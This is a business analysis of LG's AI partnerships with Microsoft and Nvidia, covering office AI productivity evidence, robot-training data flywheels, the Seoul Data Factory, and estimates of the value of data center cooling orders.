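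*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), by Eleanor Dillon, Sonia Jaffe and colleagues, is stronger evidence because the researchers gave a randomly chosen group access to Copilot and used computer records to compare their activity with that of the others. The study covered 7,137 office workers at 66 companies for six months. In the second half of the experiment, the 80% of the group who used the tool spent about two hours less on email each week. They also worked less outside normal hours. The study found no change in the amount or mix of tasks people did. Several of the researchers worked for Microsoft, which makes that last result more convincing, since Microsoft would have preferred a different one.

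Some of the disagreement comes from what each study measured. An employee can truthfully report saving 26 minutes a day while the department's output stays the same, if they use the time to check work more carefully or go home earlier. One person using an AI assistant also can't shorten a meeting or an approval process that involves ten others. Copilot was better at summarizing text than at analyzing a spreadsheet, so an office that mostly handles email would benefit more than a finance team.

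Even modest time savings could justify the price. If an office worker costs LG $60,000 a year for 1,800 hours of work, a year of E7 at list price costs as much as about 36 hours of that work, or roughly 45 minutes a week. The two hours saved on email would more than cover this if LG got something useful from the time. Heavy users of Cowork would need to save more. Someone who spent $100 a week on credits would have to save about three more hours a week to cover them.

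All three studies tested versions of Copilot from 2023 and 2024, before Cowork existed. Today's models are much more capable, so the old results may well understate what LG's staff could save. Microsoft's evidence for Cowork is mostly customers' stories. One team used it to compare nearly 4,000 files from two versions of a product, which Microsoft says would otherwise have taken weeks. That saving is impressive, but the job was unusually suitable for Cowork, so it doesn't show how much LG's office staff would save in an average week. LG could measure that by giving E7 to randomly chosen departments first and comparing their output, errors and costs with those of the rest.

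## What does the physical AI part involve, and how does it fit with LG's work with Nvidia?

The physical AI part of the agreement centers on a "data flywheel", in which data from LG's production lines would keep improving the models that LG trains on Microsoft's cloud. LG used the same term a month earlier to describe its robot work with Nvidia. The two projects can fit together because Nvidia's robot software also runs on Microsoft's cloud, but LG hasn't explained how it will divide the work.

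### How would the flywheel work?

Suppose LG wants a robot arm to push a wiring connector into a washing machine's control board. A conventional industrial robot repeats a programmed movement, so it fails if the cable hangs a few millimeters from its usual place. A trained model calculates each movement from camera images and force readings, so the arm can adjust.

A worker first guides the arm by remote control through a few hundred insertions. Computers beside the robot record the images, the position of every joint, the force on the gripper and the worker's commands. Engineers then clean the recordings. They match the timing of the cameras and sensors, note the type of connector, and mark whether it clicked into place.

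During training, the model receives a recorded image and sensor readings and predicts the worker's next movement. The training program adjusts the model to make the prediction more accurate, and repeats this millions of times. Engineers usually start with a robot foundation model, which has already learned many tasks, and adapt it with the new recordings. Many robot foundation models are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn images and a written instruction into movements.

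The engineers next test the model in simulation, where a virtual arm can try thousands of insertions without breaking a board. Simulators are less reliable for friction and bending cables, so the model also has to pass tests on a real arm before the engineers use it on the production line.

When the arm fails there, a worker takes over by remote control and finishes the job. Recordings of these corrections are especially useful because they start from mistakes the robot makes, which careful demonstrations rarely include. Engineers add the recordings to the training data and retrain the model.

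| Step | Where the computing happens |
|---|---|
| Record demonstrations | On site |
| Clean and label the recordings | On site or in the cloud |
| Train the model | In the cloud or another large data center |
| Test it in simulation | In the cloud or another large data center |
| Run it on the robot | On site |
| Collect failures and corrections | On site, then upload |
| Retrain | In the cloud or another large data center |

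Training and simulation suit a cloud because they need many GPUs for days or weeks and then none until the next round. Controlling the arm does not suit a cloud because commands could arrive too late. If they took 50 milliseconds to arrive from a distant data center, an arm moving at 10 centimeters a second would travel 5 millimeters in the meantime, enough to miss the socket. A network fault would also stop the line.

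### How much does more data help?

In many machine learning systems, error falls roughly as a power of the amount of data. If that power were −0.3, to take an illustrative figure, ten times the data would cut the error roughly in half (10^−0.3 ≈ 0.5). A robot that failed 8% of the time after 1,000 hours of data would then fail about 4% of the time after 10,000 hours and 2% after 100,000. Cutting the failure rate to a tenth would take more than 2,000 times the data. The real power depends on the task and on how engineers measure error.

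The variety of the data also matters. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), Lin, Hu and colleagues collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran over 15,000 tests on real robots. Performance in new situations followed a rough power law in the number of different environments and objects. After enough demonstrations for each one, more made little difference. Four people working for one afternoon collected enough varied data for about 90% success on two tasks, in places and with objects that were new to the robot. On a line with 1,000 insertions a day, that success rate would still mean about 100 failures daily.

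The American company Generalist AI reported a power law at a much larger scale in *GEN-0* (2025). It trained models on 270,000 hours of real-world handling tasks and found that their error in predicting movements fell predictably as the data grew. But a small improvement in prediction doesn't always mean that a robot completes more tasks.

Robots can improve faster by learning on the job. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Luo, Xu and colleagues let robots practice on real equipment while people stepped in to correct them. One task, similar to the connector example, was inserting a memory module into a computer's motherboard. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training per task, the robots succeeded almost every time. On average, they succeeded twice as often as robots that only imitated demonstrations, and worked 1.8 times as fast.

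Physical Intelligence, another American robotics company, used a similar idea to improve a general-purpose model. In *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025), it trained the model on demonstrations, corrections and the robot's own attempts at jobs such as assembling boxes and making espresso. The company reported that this more than doubled the number of jobs completed per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate.

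These two experiments are the best evidence that a flywheel can work, because they tested the part of the loop in which robots learn from their own mistakes. They also suggest that a few hours of the right corrections can be more useful than a very large general dataset. But success with one socket on one bench doesn't show that a robot can handle next year's washing machine model.

### When does the loop stall?

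The loop can stall if the data is too uniform. A robot on a steady production line might repeat one insertion 300,000 times a year under the same lamps, with the same part in the same tray. According to Lin and colleagues' findings, most of those recordings would add very little. 황 (2026) explains in *LG전자, '로봇 두뇌' 키우는 데이터팩토리 본격 가동⋯내년 50만시간 확보* that a robot has to reassess the situation when an object's position or shape, the lighting or the order of work changes. A company with many factories and products has an advantage here if it records its data in compatible formats.

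Conditions can also change faster than the model improves. A new supplier's connector may be slightly stiffer, or a redesigned board may hide the socket from the camera. The failure rate then jumps, and engineers need new demonstrations to retrain the model. This is manageable if retraining takes a day but expensive if it takes a month.

Mistakes are a more basic problem, because the robot needs them to learn but many would be too expensive for the factory. A failed insertion may bend a pin and ruin a board. Managers will sensibly keep an unreliable robot on easy jobs, so it will collect little data about hard ones.

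The robot also learns more slowly as it becomes more reliable, because there are fewer failures to study. At 1,000 insertions a day, it fails 50 times at 95% reliability but only once at 99.9%, so the last few improvements may take months.

Companies can avoid some of these problems by building a place where robots can practice without stopping a real production line. LG has built one with help from Nvidia.

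### What did LG agree with Nvidia?

Koo and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met at LG's headquarters in Seoul on 8 June 2026. Lyu Jae-cheol of LG Electronics and Madison Huang, who directs marketing for Nvidia's robotics and simulation products, also took part. The Asia Business Daily's *LG and NVIDIA Strengthen Next-Generation AI Alliance by Uniting 'One LG' Capabilities* reports that the companies planned to cooperate on robots, data centers and vehicles, and to develop reference robots together, which are model designs that other developers can build on. Jensen Huang told reporters afterwards that robotics was one of the most important fields in the partnership.

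Nvidia also announced that the companies were building an "AI factory", its term for an AI data center. LG would use it to train models, run simulations and check the results before putting them into products. Huang describes a much broader, long-term ambition to use shared data and AI to connect everything from buying raw materials to delivery.

The memorandum that Koo and Jensen Huang signed in Santa Clara, California, on 13 August was more specific. It covered robots, AI factories and mobility, and set up a joint task force for research, on-site tests and commercialization, according to Money Today's *LG's Koo Kwang-mo reunites with Jensen Huang in the U.S*. LG also attached dates to several projects:

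| Project | Planned date |
|---|---|
| Trial of the CLOiD robot at LG's washing machine factory in Tennessee | By the end of 2026 |
| Humanoid robot that walks on two legs | First quarter of 2027 |
| First AI factory, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin system | First half of 2027 |
| 80-megawatt AI factory in Cheonan | First half of 2028 |

LG is developing the humanoid with Isaac GR00T, Nvidia's robot foundation model and related tools. An Nvidia Jetson Thor computer inside the robot will run the model, and Nvidia's Halos system will provide safety functions. LG Electronics will make the actuators that move the joints, LG Innotek the sensors, and LG Energy Solution the batteries.

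An actuator combines a motor, gears and control electronics. LG makes more than 40 million motors a year for its appliances, according to *LG·엔비디아 휴머노이드 내년 1분기 출격…美공장에 투입* (박, 2026). A robot joint needs more precise control than a washing machine drum, but LG's experience in making motors cheaply and in large numbers is a strength.

In mid-November LG still aimed to show the humanoid in the first quarter of 2027. 황 (2026) reports in *LG전자, 한국로봇산업진흥원과 휴머노이드 로봇 품질 경쟁력 강화* that LG had also signed a memorandum with a Korean robotics institute to develop safety tests for humanoids, and planned to seek trial certification for CLOiD. LG expects to build up its industrial robot business first and to expand into home humanoids around 2030.

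CLOiD, which LG showed in January 2026, has wheels instead of legs. The Tennessee trial will probably be a better test of LG's progress than the humanoid's debut, because success on a working line is easy to measure, for example by parts handled per hour and how often a person has to step in.

The Nvidia agreement is only a memorandum, but it has specific products, dates and a task force. Nvidia soon approved LG's cooling unit and battery system. LG's plans with Microsoft for physical AI have no comparable product or date.

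### What happens in the Seoul Data Factory?

LG trains robots at its Data Factory, which covers 10,000 square meters across four floors in southern Seoul. CLOiD robots practice cleaning in a copy of a home, and moving, stacking and assembling parts in a copy of the Tennessee factory. In other areas, LG trains robots for LG CNS's logistics systems and mechanical hands for LG Innotek. LG planned to have several hundred robots there by the end of 2026, according to LG Electronics (2026).

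Nvidia's software can turn a recording of one real task into many virtual versions with different object positions and working conditions. LG expected to have 100,000 hours of real and synthetic data by the end of 2026 and, according to 황, plans to reach about 500,000 hours in 2027. Under the illustrative power law above, five times as much data would cut errors by about 38% if the new hours were as varied and realistic as the old ones.

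LG has not said how many of those hours are real. Three hundred robots working eight hours a day could record 100,000 hours in about six weeks, so much of the data could be real once the fleet is complete. But LG was still adding robots in the autumn, and synthetic data may well make up most of the first 100,000 hours. Synthetic data is cheap to produce and can add useful variety, but it repeats the simulator's errors. Generalist AI already had 270,000 hours of real data in November 2025, so LG's total alone would not make it a world leader.

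LG calls this arrangement a data flywheel too. The company wants to add data from decades of manufacturing and logistics, and to record skilled workers' know-how so that robots can learn it, according to *엔비디아 매디슨 황, LG '로봇 훈련소' 찾았다…클로이드 12년치 데이터 학습* (권, 2026).

LG says it has 770 terabytes of manufacturing and production data from the past decade, collected at 31 plants in 14 countries. That is less than it sounds, since 100,000 hours of recordings from a robot's cameras would take up about 675 terabytes if the cameras together produced 15 megabits of compressed video a second. Much of the older data is probably machine readings and inspection results, which can help predict faults but don't show a robot how to move its hand. The factories may be more valuable to LG than their archives, because it can put cameras and robots in them now.

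In October LG said it would open part of the Data Factory to Korean companies, universities and research institutes, and collect data from other makers' humanoids. *LG전자 양재 데이터팩토리, 산-학-연에 개방한다* (류, 2026) reports that the site will reproduce working conditions in nine industries, from food and textiles to shipbuilding. This should help with the problem of variety, since no single LG factory has such a wide range of tasks.

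On 3 December LG and South Korea's industry ministry formally opened the shared part of the program. They aim to produce 60,000 hours of data with start-ups and universities and release it free, according to 안 (2026) in *"로봇 상용화 지원사격"…LG전자 6만시간 개방·정부 전주기 전략 시동*. They aim to finish by 2030 and give the data to members of the robotics section of the government-backed M.AX manufacturing alliance, according to 吳 (2026) in *韓國攜手 LG 電子建資料工廠 拚 2030 年產出 6 萬小時機器人動作數據*. The government plans to set standards for data formats and quality by March 2027, build ten more industry-specific data factories, and collect data from about 1,700 robots in public service.

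### What does Microsoft offer for robots?

Microsoft's main physical AI product is the Azure Physical AI Toolchain, software that developers can download and run on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft announced it in March 2026 at Nvidia's annual conference and built it around Nvidia's blueprint for a robot data factory (Microsoft, 2026).

The toolchain covers most of the steps in the connector example. According to Microsoft's *Physical AI Toolchain*, an Nvidia Jetson computer beside the robot records demonstrations, compresses them and uploads them. Cloud software checks their quality and converts them to a standard format for training. Nvidia's Isaac programs provide the simulation, and Azure's machine learning service helps manage the training.

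FieldAI, Hexagon Robotics, Linker Vision and Teradyne Robotics were among the first companies to test the toolchain, which they use to generate and evaluate data, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia announces open physical AI data factory blueprint for robots and more*. LG would therefore not be the first robot maker on Microsoft's system. This reduces the technical risk, but LG's competitors can use the same tools.

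Microsoft has also developed Rho-alpha, a robot model that converts spoken or written language into movements for two-armed robots and uses touch as well as vision. Microsoft's *Rho-Alpha* describes how the model learns from operators' corrections while the robot is working, without a separate round of retraining. If this works reliably in factories, it could shorten the slowest part of the flywheel. LG has not announced any plan to use Rho-alpha, and its humanoid will use Nvidia's model.

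| | Nvidia | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Sells GPUs for data centers and small computers for robots | Rents out GPUs in its cloud |
| Robot models | GR00T | Rho-alpha |
| Simulation | Isaac and Omniverse, with Cosmos for synthetic data | Runs Nvidia's simulation software on Azure |
| Data tools | Blueprint for generating and evaluating robot data | Storage, checking, conversion and management of training |
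| Announced robot with LG | Humanoid, due in early 2027 | None |

Nvidia is the more important partner for the robots. Its technology is in the machines, the simulator and the training computers, and replacing all three would take LG years. Microsoft's role is easier to replace, because the cloud company Nebius has also connected its service to Nvidia's robot data tools, and Amazon and Google also rent out GPUs. Microsoft's main advantages are that it has data centers in many countries and that LG may already use its cloud for office work.

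### Which work would go to which partner?

LG and Microsoft have not said which models they would train on Azure. That has become harder to predict since August, because LG also plans to train its robot foundation model in the AI factories it is building with Nvidia's technology. If most of the training happens there, LG will need less of Microsoft's cloud.

LG could sensibly use Azure until its own sites are ready, and afterwards for short periods of heavy demand. Owning GPUs is usually cheaper than renting them if they are in use nearly all the time, but not for a large job every few months. LG could also use Azure for factories abroad. The Tennessee plant, for example, could send its recordings to an American data center instead of to South Korea, and receive the updated model from there.

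The cost of cloud computing for LG's robots could vary widely with the scale of training. Microsoft prices a cloud machine with an A100, an older Nvidia GPU, at about $3.06 an hour. At that rate, adapting a model on 64 of these machines for a week would cost about $33,000. Training a large model on 1,000 of them for 30 days would cost about $2.2 million, not counting storage and failed attempts. Newer GPUs cost more per hour but finish sooner. LG might therefore spend less on cloud computing for its robots than on office subscriptions, unless it trains very large models or trains models often.

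LG's work with Nvidia and Microsoft may also overlap in vehicles. LG is developing a vehicle computer based on Nvidia's DRIVE Hyperion platform, and its agreement with Microsoft covers AI models for mobility. These plans need not conflict, since Nvidia's hardware could run in the car while Microsoft's cloud trained the software. That would be close to what LG and Microsoft first proposed in 2019.

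### Who may use LG's factory data?

Business customers of a large cloud service normally keep ownership of their files, and the contract limits what the provider may do with them, so putting data on Microsoft's servers does not by itself give Microsoft the right to use it. Microsoft also says it wants robotics customers to adapt cloud-hosted models "using their own data for their own robots". This is reassuring for LG, but it describes a product rather than the terms of this partnership.

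A joint flywheel could need special contract terms, because both companies' platforms would contribute to it. The raw recordings are the simplest case, and LG would almost certainly insist on keeping them. Trained models are harder, because a version of Rho-alpha that LG adapted with recordings of its best assembly workers would contain both LG's know-how and Microsoft's work. A contract would have to settle whether LG could move that model to another cloud, and whether Microsoft could use the corrections to improve the version it offers to other manufacturers.

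LG wants to build its own robot foundation model while also using Nvidia's GR00T, which suggests that it doesn't want to depend entirely on a model its competitors can use. LG's data is one of the few things that could make its model different.

LG is also considering selling recordings from the Data Factory and building similar sites for other companies, although 황 notes that improving its own robots comes first. The 60,000 free hours are 12% of the 500,000 LG hopes to have in 2027. LG would need to keep the right to distribute at least those hours, so it has a strong reason to refuse any partner exclusive rights to everything the Data Factory produces.

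Selling data would probably be a small business for LG for some time. 황 cites an estimate by the market research firm Emergen Research that the world market for robot training data was worth $1.05 billion in 2025. A tenth of that would be about $105 million, or less than 0.2% of LG Electronics' revenue that year. Recordings from real production lines may be worth more to LG if it keeps them, especially if they reveal how it makes its products.

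The data concerns LG's employees and customers too. Factory video shows people at work, and privacy rules differ among the 14 countries where LG has plants. Recordings from a warehouse that uses LG CNS's robots may contain a client's confidential information. LG would need permission or a clear legal basis to use such material for training, whichever company's cloud it chose.

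## Will Microsoft buy from LG, and what could the orders be worth?

Microsoft is adding data centers quickly enough to need more cooling equipment, and LG has shown since September that it can win a very large contract in North America. LG chillers will probably cool some of Microsoft's servers, though a contractor or landlord may be the one buying them. The orders would matter to LG's cooling division but would hardly change LG Electronics' total revenue.

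### How much is Microsoft building?

Microsoft's capital spending, which covers buildings, equipment and some leases, was $45.2 billion in the three months to September 2026. *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports that the company expects to spend more than $50 billion in the following quarter and about $170 billion in all of 2026. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together should spend more than $700 billion this year, so Microsoft accounts for roughly a quarter of the total.

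In July, Microsoft (2026) told investors that it had opened 88 data centers in the year to June. It had added a gigawatt of capacity in the last quarter and expected to roughly double its total capacity in two years. It opened another 24 data centers between July and September, according to 陆 (2026).

Chips take most of the money, however. Microsoft divides its capital spending into short-lived assets, mainly processors, and long-lived assets such as data centers. Chillers and pipes normally last as long as a building's other machinery, so they most likely belong to the long-lived part. 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026) gives the short-lived share for the latest quarter and the same quarter a year earlier, which makes it possible to estimate what was left:

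| Quarter | Capital spending | Short-lived share | Left for long-lived assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | About $35 billion | Half | About $17 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $41 billion | Two thirds | About $14 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $45.2 billion | Three quarters | About $11 billion |

Microsoft's total spending rose by 30% over the year, but the part that pays for buildings and cooling fell by about a third. The record total is therefore a poor guide to demand for chillers.

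Part of the fall comes from accounting. Directions on Microsoft (2026) explains that since July Microsoft has assumed its data centers will last 25 years instead of 15. A 15-year lease used to cover a building's whole expected life, so Microsoft treated it much like a purchase and included it in capital spending. The same lease now covers only 60% of the building's expected life and can count as ordinary rent. Microsoft may be using as many new buildings as before while reporting less capital spending.

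In the April–June quarter, $5.6 billion of Microsoft's capital spending went to finance leases, mostly for large data center sites. The developer of a leased building usually buys the chillers, perhaps to Microsoft's specification, so LG has to persuade developers and their contractors as well as Microsoft.

### What could slow the building down?

Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*, points out that Microsoft spent less in the September quarter than its forecast of more than $50 billion. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said this was partly because other companies delivered computing capacity late. 财联社 gives Microsoft's earlier forecast for the year as $175 billion. If that forecast also covered calendar 2026, the new figure is about $5 billion lower, close to the quarter's shortfall, so Microsoft does not expect to catch up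 by December.

The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 lists slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging as limits on data center growth. Local opposition is another limit. On 3 November, American voters sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, by CNBC's count.

These obstacles would affect LG's products differently. A site without a grid connection doesn't need chillers yet, but it may need batteries. A shortage of cooling equipment would help LG, because buyers would have to look beyond their usual suppliers. A shortage of memory would hurt every cooling supplier, because it would leave data centers with fewer servers to cool.

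Weak demand for computing is a smaller risk in the near term. Hood said that Microsoft still has more demand than it can supply. Business customers had signed contracts for $677 billion of future revenue by the end of September, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*. Herrera adds that the AI company Anthropic must spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. Such contracts make it unlikely that Microsoft will suddenly stop adding capacity, but they don't guarantee that it will keep adding a gigawatt every quarter.

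### What has LG signed since September?

LG Electronics has announced four agreements on data center cooling since Koo's trip to Redmond. Only one is a sale, and none names Microsoft.

| Partner | Date | Purpose | Is it a sale? | Is Microsoft named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Enmove | Signed 21 September | Develop refrigerants, lubricants and immersion cooling | No | No |
| AIR Control Concepts | Announced 5 October | Supply chillers for projects of more than 5 gigawatts | Yes | No |
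| GS Engineering & Construction and GRC | Signed 13 October | Test immersion cooling and develop a standard design | No | No |
| GS Neotek | Signed 30 November | Combine LG's equipment with GS Neotek's installation work | No | No |

The AIR contract matters most. AIR serves large operators, which could include Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. Don Kwack, head of LG Electronics in North America, called the agreement an inflection point for the company's chiller business there, according to Evertiq's *LG secures supply deal to boost AI data center cooling business* (2026).

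LG increased its investment soon afterwards. On 8 October, 박 (2026), in *LG전자, 3분기 만에 영업익 4조…'코로나 특수' 때 1년치 벌어[종합]* put LG's spending on new chiller production at 150 billion won and reported that the Virginia factory was expected to start production in the first half of 2027. By 28 October the figure was 220 billion won. LG's chief financial officer, Kim Chang-tae, said the company would add capacity in stages as orders grew, according to 박 (2026), in *LG전자 김창태 CFO "AI 냉각 수주 3조 돌파…로봇부품 선점*. This is sensible because LG would otherwise risk building factories for orders that never arrive.

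The agreement with SK Enmove, the lubricants company that already works with LG on immersion cooling, is mainly about chemicals. *LG Electronics, SK Enmove team up on AI data center cooling* (Jo, 2026) reports that the companies want refrigerants with a global warming potential below 150, meaning that a kilogram traps less than 150 times as much heat as a kilogram of carbon dioxide. The refrigerants must also be free of PFAS, a group of very long-lasting chemicals that regulators are starting to restrict. SK Enmove will develop the candidates and LG will test them in its machines. If this succeeds, it could help LG sell chillers in places with strict rules, such as Europe, but it is unlikely to influence an order in 2027.

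Under the October memorandum, GS Engineering & Construction will draw up a standard building design and run a test site, GRC will provide immersion tanks and controls, and LG will provide the cooling and its operating data. Immersion cooling affects a building's structure, pipes and power supply as well as its cooling machines (황, 2026, *LG전자, GS건설·美 GRC와 AIDC 액침냉각 기술 공동개발*). An operator can't easily add it to a finished hall, so there is good reason to involve a construction company early.

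The GS Neotek memorandum addresses a more immediate problem, possible disputes over who is responsible when cooling equipment supplied by one company and installed by another performs badly. LG and GS Neotek plan to agree on joint specifications at the design stage. They will start with data centers for GS Group and later pursue hyperscale and overseas projects, Voltgrid News reports. The arrangement could give LG more operating experience with its CDUs, but Microsoft would probably want an installer with an established local workforce for an American site.

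### What could Microsoft's orders be worth?

LG's own figures allow a rough estimate of the price of its chillers. Its orders for AI data center cooling grew by about 2.4 trillion won, to more than 3 trillion, between the end of June and late October, probably mainly because of the AIR contract. If AIR accounts for the whole increase, and LG will supply all the chillers for 5 gigawatts, the price is:

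2,400 billion won ÷ 5,000 megawatts = 480 million won per megawatt

That is about $340,000 per megawatt at 1,400 won to the dollar. LG has not published this figure, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. As a loose check, LG's 2025 deal for more than 100 chillers was worth "tens of millions of dollars", or between $200,000 and $900,000 per chiller. The two prices are consistent if each chiller serves one or two megawatts.

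The scenario for Microsoft rests on the following assumptions:

| Assumption | Basis | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft adds 4 gigawatts a year | Four times the gigawatt it added in April–June 2026 | Construction could speed up or slow down |
| Chillers cost 480 million won per megawatt | The estimate from LG's orders | Other customers may account for part of the increase, or LG may supply only some of AIR's chillers |
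| Every new megawatt needs chillers | Microsoft's recent designs use them | Some sites could use dry coolers, and some leased capacity may already have chillers |
| LG sells only chillers | They are its most established data center product | LG could also sell CDUs |
| LG earns a 7% operating margin | Its cooling division earned nearly this in 2025 | The margin was 4% in the third quarter of 2026 |

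On these assumptions, all the chillers for Microsoft's new capacity would cost 1.92 trillion won a year, or about $1.4 billion. LG's part would depend on its share of the orders, which is the least certain number of all:

| LG's share | Sales per year | Compared with LG Electronics' 2025 revenue | Operating profit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96 billion won ($69 million) | 0.1% | 7 billion won |
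| 10% | 192 billion won ($137 million) | 0.2% | 13 billion won |
| 25% | 480 billion won ($343 million) | 0.5% | 34 billion won |
| 50% | 960 billion won ($686 million) | 1.1% | 67 billion won |

Supplying 25% of Microsoft's new chillers would be a great success for a new supplier. It would provide nearly half of the 1 trillion won that LG wants to earn from chillers in 2027, and add about 5% to the cooling division's 2025 revenue. But it would have little effect on LG Electronics as a whole. LG would need to supply about 62% of Microsoft's new chillers for the operating profit to cover the list price of E7 subscriptions for 50,000 people.

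If LG also sold CDUs, and they cost as much per megawatt as the chillers, which is only a guess, its sales at each share would double. Even then, a quarter of Microsoft's orders would be worth only about 1% of LG Electronics' revenue. Battery sales could be larger, but they would appear in LG Energy Solution's accounts.

The reputation LG would gain from a Microsoft order might be more valuable than the order itself. Other hyperscalers would know that LG's equipment had passed Microsoft's checks, and the four largest together spend about four times as much as Microsoft alone. The benefit would be smaller if Microsoft insisted on keeping the order secret.

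### Who else wants the orders?

LG has several large competitors, and most of them sell both chillers and CDUs. Vertiv and Schneider Electric specialize in equipment for data centers and also supply power systems. Schneider strengthened its liquid cooling by buying a controlling stake in the American company Motivair. Carrier, Trane and Daikin are among the world's largest makers of air conditioning for big buildings. Daikin bought the liquid-cooling company Chilldyne in 2025. Samsung Electronics entered the market the same year by agreeing to buy FläktGroup, a European maker of ventilation and data center cooling, for 1.5 billion euros.

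Demand for liquid cooling is growing quickly enough to attract all of them. 박 cites an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that 53% of AI chips will use liquid cooling in 2026, up from about 33% in 2025, and that nearly 60% will in 2027. Another firm, MarketsandMarkets, expects the market for liquid cooling in AI data centers to grow from $3.5 billion in 2026 to $20.4 billion in 2032. Such forecasts depend heavily on what each firm counts. LG's cooling orders this year already equal about 60% of the $3.5 billion forecast for 2026, but most are probably for chillers, which the forecast may leave out.

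LG's competitors have several advantages. Carrier, Trane and Daikin have sold chillers in North America for decades and have many technicians there, a serious advantage because a broken chiller needs someone on site within hours. Vertiv and Schneider have long experience of keeping data centers running. They can also offer cooling and power together, so "One LG" is less unusual than LG's publicity suggests. Trane also sells a CDU rated at up to 2.5 megawatts, comparable to LG's largest approved model.

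LG's clearest advantage is that its companies cover everything from battery cells to data center operation, a range that a rival would need partners to match. But this matters less to Microsoft than it would to a smaller operator. Buying E7 won't set LG apart either, because Microsoft says the accounting firm EY alone has deployed it to 400,000 employees.

A lower price is also unlikely to decide whether Microsoft buys from LG. In April–June 2026 Microsoft spent about $27 billion on short-lived assets and added a gigawatt of capacity, which works out to roughly $27 million of chips and related equipment per new megawatt. That figure is approximate because some of the equipment would have gone into other sites. At that rate, a 100-megawatt hall would hold about $2.7 billion of computing equipment. It would also need about $34 million of chillers, so a 10% discount on them would save $3.4 million.

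A delay could cost much more. If the computing equipment is useful for five years, it loses about $1.5 million in value every day, so waiting 23 days for cooling would waste as much as the chillers cost. Microsoft cares a great deal about such delays, and says it has nearly halved the time it takes to put new GPUs into use after they arrive in its largest regions.

LG could benefit from this if it can deliver sooner than its competitors, and the Virginia factory should help from 2027. Hayden Bland, AIR's president, told Evertiq that data center operators want "reliability, capacity and certainty at scale". LG is building the capacity, but it has less evidence of reliability because few large AI data centers have used its equipment for long. A cautious buyer would try LG's equipment at one or two sites before relying on it at many.

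That makes a small first order more likely than a huge one. Microsoft has reason to add a supplier, since depending on a few could delay its construction, and LG's air-cooled chillers fit its current designs. But LG and Microsoft have been discussing cooling publicly since January 2025 without announcing an order, and Microsoft may well be satisfied with its existing suppliers. The indirect routes look more promising, because AIR or a developer could put LG's chillers into a Microsoft building under an existing agreement.

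### What did investors and analysts make of it?

LG Electronics' shares rose 6.75% to 101,200 won in the first minutes of trading on 5 December 2025, after reports of the talks with Microsoft, according to 매일경제. LG said in its regulatory filing that day that there was no specific deal.

The company has about 163 million ordinary shares, so the rise of roughly 6,400 won a share added about 1 trillion won to its value. In the scenario above, a quarter of Microsoft's chiller orders would bring LG an operating profit of 34 billion won a year. At that rate, LG would take about 30 years to earn 1 trillion won before tax. Investors must have been hoping for much more than chiller orders from Microsoft, such as orders from other hyperscalers, or they were too optimistic.

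A share price also reflects both how likely investors think a deal is and how much they think it would be worth, and outsiders can't separate the two. A 6.75% rise could mean that investors saw about a one-in-three chance of a contract that would make LG 20% more valuable, or about a one-in-ten chance of one that would make it two thirds more valuable. Some buyers may have had no view on Microsoft and only expected other people to buy. 매일경제 also describes an upbeat mood around large technology companies that morning, which could explain part of the rise.

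A one-day rise in LG's shares is weak evidence of orders. The shares gained about 7% in early trading on 6 October 2026 in response to the AIR contract, a signed deal for projects of more than 5 gigawatts. They had gained almost as much in December, when LG had only held a product demonstration and some talks.

LG's third-quarter results gave analysts firmer evidence. *LG Electronics' Q3 profit rises on home appliances, auto parts* (Lee, 2026) reports that operating profit for the first nine months of 2026 rose by 55.9% to 4.03 trillion won. But third-quarter operating profit was 782 billion won, well below the market forecast of around 1 trillion. 박 attributes the gap partly to weak profits at LG Innotek, whose results LG Electronics includes in its own. LG had also bought materials at an unfavorable exchange rate in the second quarter, and probably paid for voluntary redundancies.

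Analysts nevertheless raised their target prices for the shares. *LG전자, 3분기 실적 부진에도 목표가 상향···AI 냉각솔루션 기대* (문, 2026) reports that they expected cooling products to improve the company's results in 2027, with the new orders starting to add to revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026. They also warned that shipping costs and a seasonally weak period would delay any improvement in profits.

Their case is more convincing than the excitement of December 2025 because it rests on orders that LG has already won. It still depends on LG making a good profit on them, and LG has not disclosed the margin on the AIR contract. The 3 trillion won of orders would produce a total profit of 210 billion won over the delivery period at a 7% margin, or 120 billion won at 4%, the cooling division's margin in the third quarter.
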